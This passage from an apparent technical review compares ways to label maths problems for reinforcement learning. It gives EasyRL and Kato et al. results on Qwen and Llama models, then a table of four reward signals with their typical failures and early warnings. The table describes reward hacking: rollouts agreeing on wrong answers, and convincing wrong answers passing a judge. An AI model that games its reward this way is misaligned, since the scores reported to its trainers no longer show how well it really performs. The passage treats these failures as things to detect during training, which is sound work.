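2. It answers each of 18,000 harder problems twice. If the two answers match, they become the label.
3. If they differ, the model reviews them and may settle on one. The most uncertain problems wait for a later round.
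4. The model trains on the labelled and newly labelled problems together, and the process repeats for three rounds.

On five maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.5 before training, 43.3 after training on the 2,000 labels alone and 50.6 with EasyRL. Training on true answers to all 20,000 problems gave 49.5. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also scored higher with EasyRL than with full labelling, at 40.3 compared with 39.5.

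These leads over full labelling amount to only one or two questions on the smallest tests, because a single AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.67 points. The Qwen2.5-Math family also gained so much from random rewards. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, EasyRL scored 24.9, compared with 23.6 for the 2,000 labels alone. The method clearly made good use of unlabelled problems on Qwen, but the evidence that easy labels can replace hard ones is weak.

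Kato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 200 labelled problems to recognise whether a solution was correct. They used it to check solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems and kept the 2,911 about which it was most confident. A model trained on these and the original 200 scored 30.1%, compared with 26.6% for the 200 alone and 30.6% for 3,000 labelled problems. The method needed 700 labelled problems in total, because they used another 500 to decide when to stop training. The test set had only 500 problems, so the gain of 3.5 points amounts to about 18 of them.

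A project with a few hundred trusted answers therefore has to choose between training on them for small gains and using them to detect when training goes wrong. Keeping the first 200 for auditing seems better, since the gains are too small to make up for an undetected collapse.

### The four signals side by side

The costs in this table are for checking answers, and leave out the much larger cost of training the solver.

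| | Majority vote | Execution or proof | Document | Judge or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains covered | Questions with one short final answer | Code, formal maths, puzzles and simulations | Any subject with reliable text, if answers are easy to compare | Almost any written task |
| Cost | Several answers per question, often the same ones used for training | A run or two per program, but many attempts for a proof | Collecting text, then reading a passage for each question | A model call per answer, plus preference data for a reward model |
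| Source of outside information | None after the original training | The interpreter, simulator or proof checker | The text | Human preferences or a separate model, but none if the solver judges itself |
| Typical failure | Rollouts agree on a wrong answer | Correct answers to pointless, ambiguous or mistranslated tasks | The key is wrong, or the question makes no sense without the page | Convincing wrong answers pass |
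| Earliest warning | Agreement rises faster than accuracy on trusted questions | Tasks become longer, stranger or more alike while scores on target problems stall | Readers with the source page reject a growing share of keys | The pass rate rises while a judge that solves first accepts no more than before |
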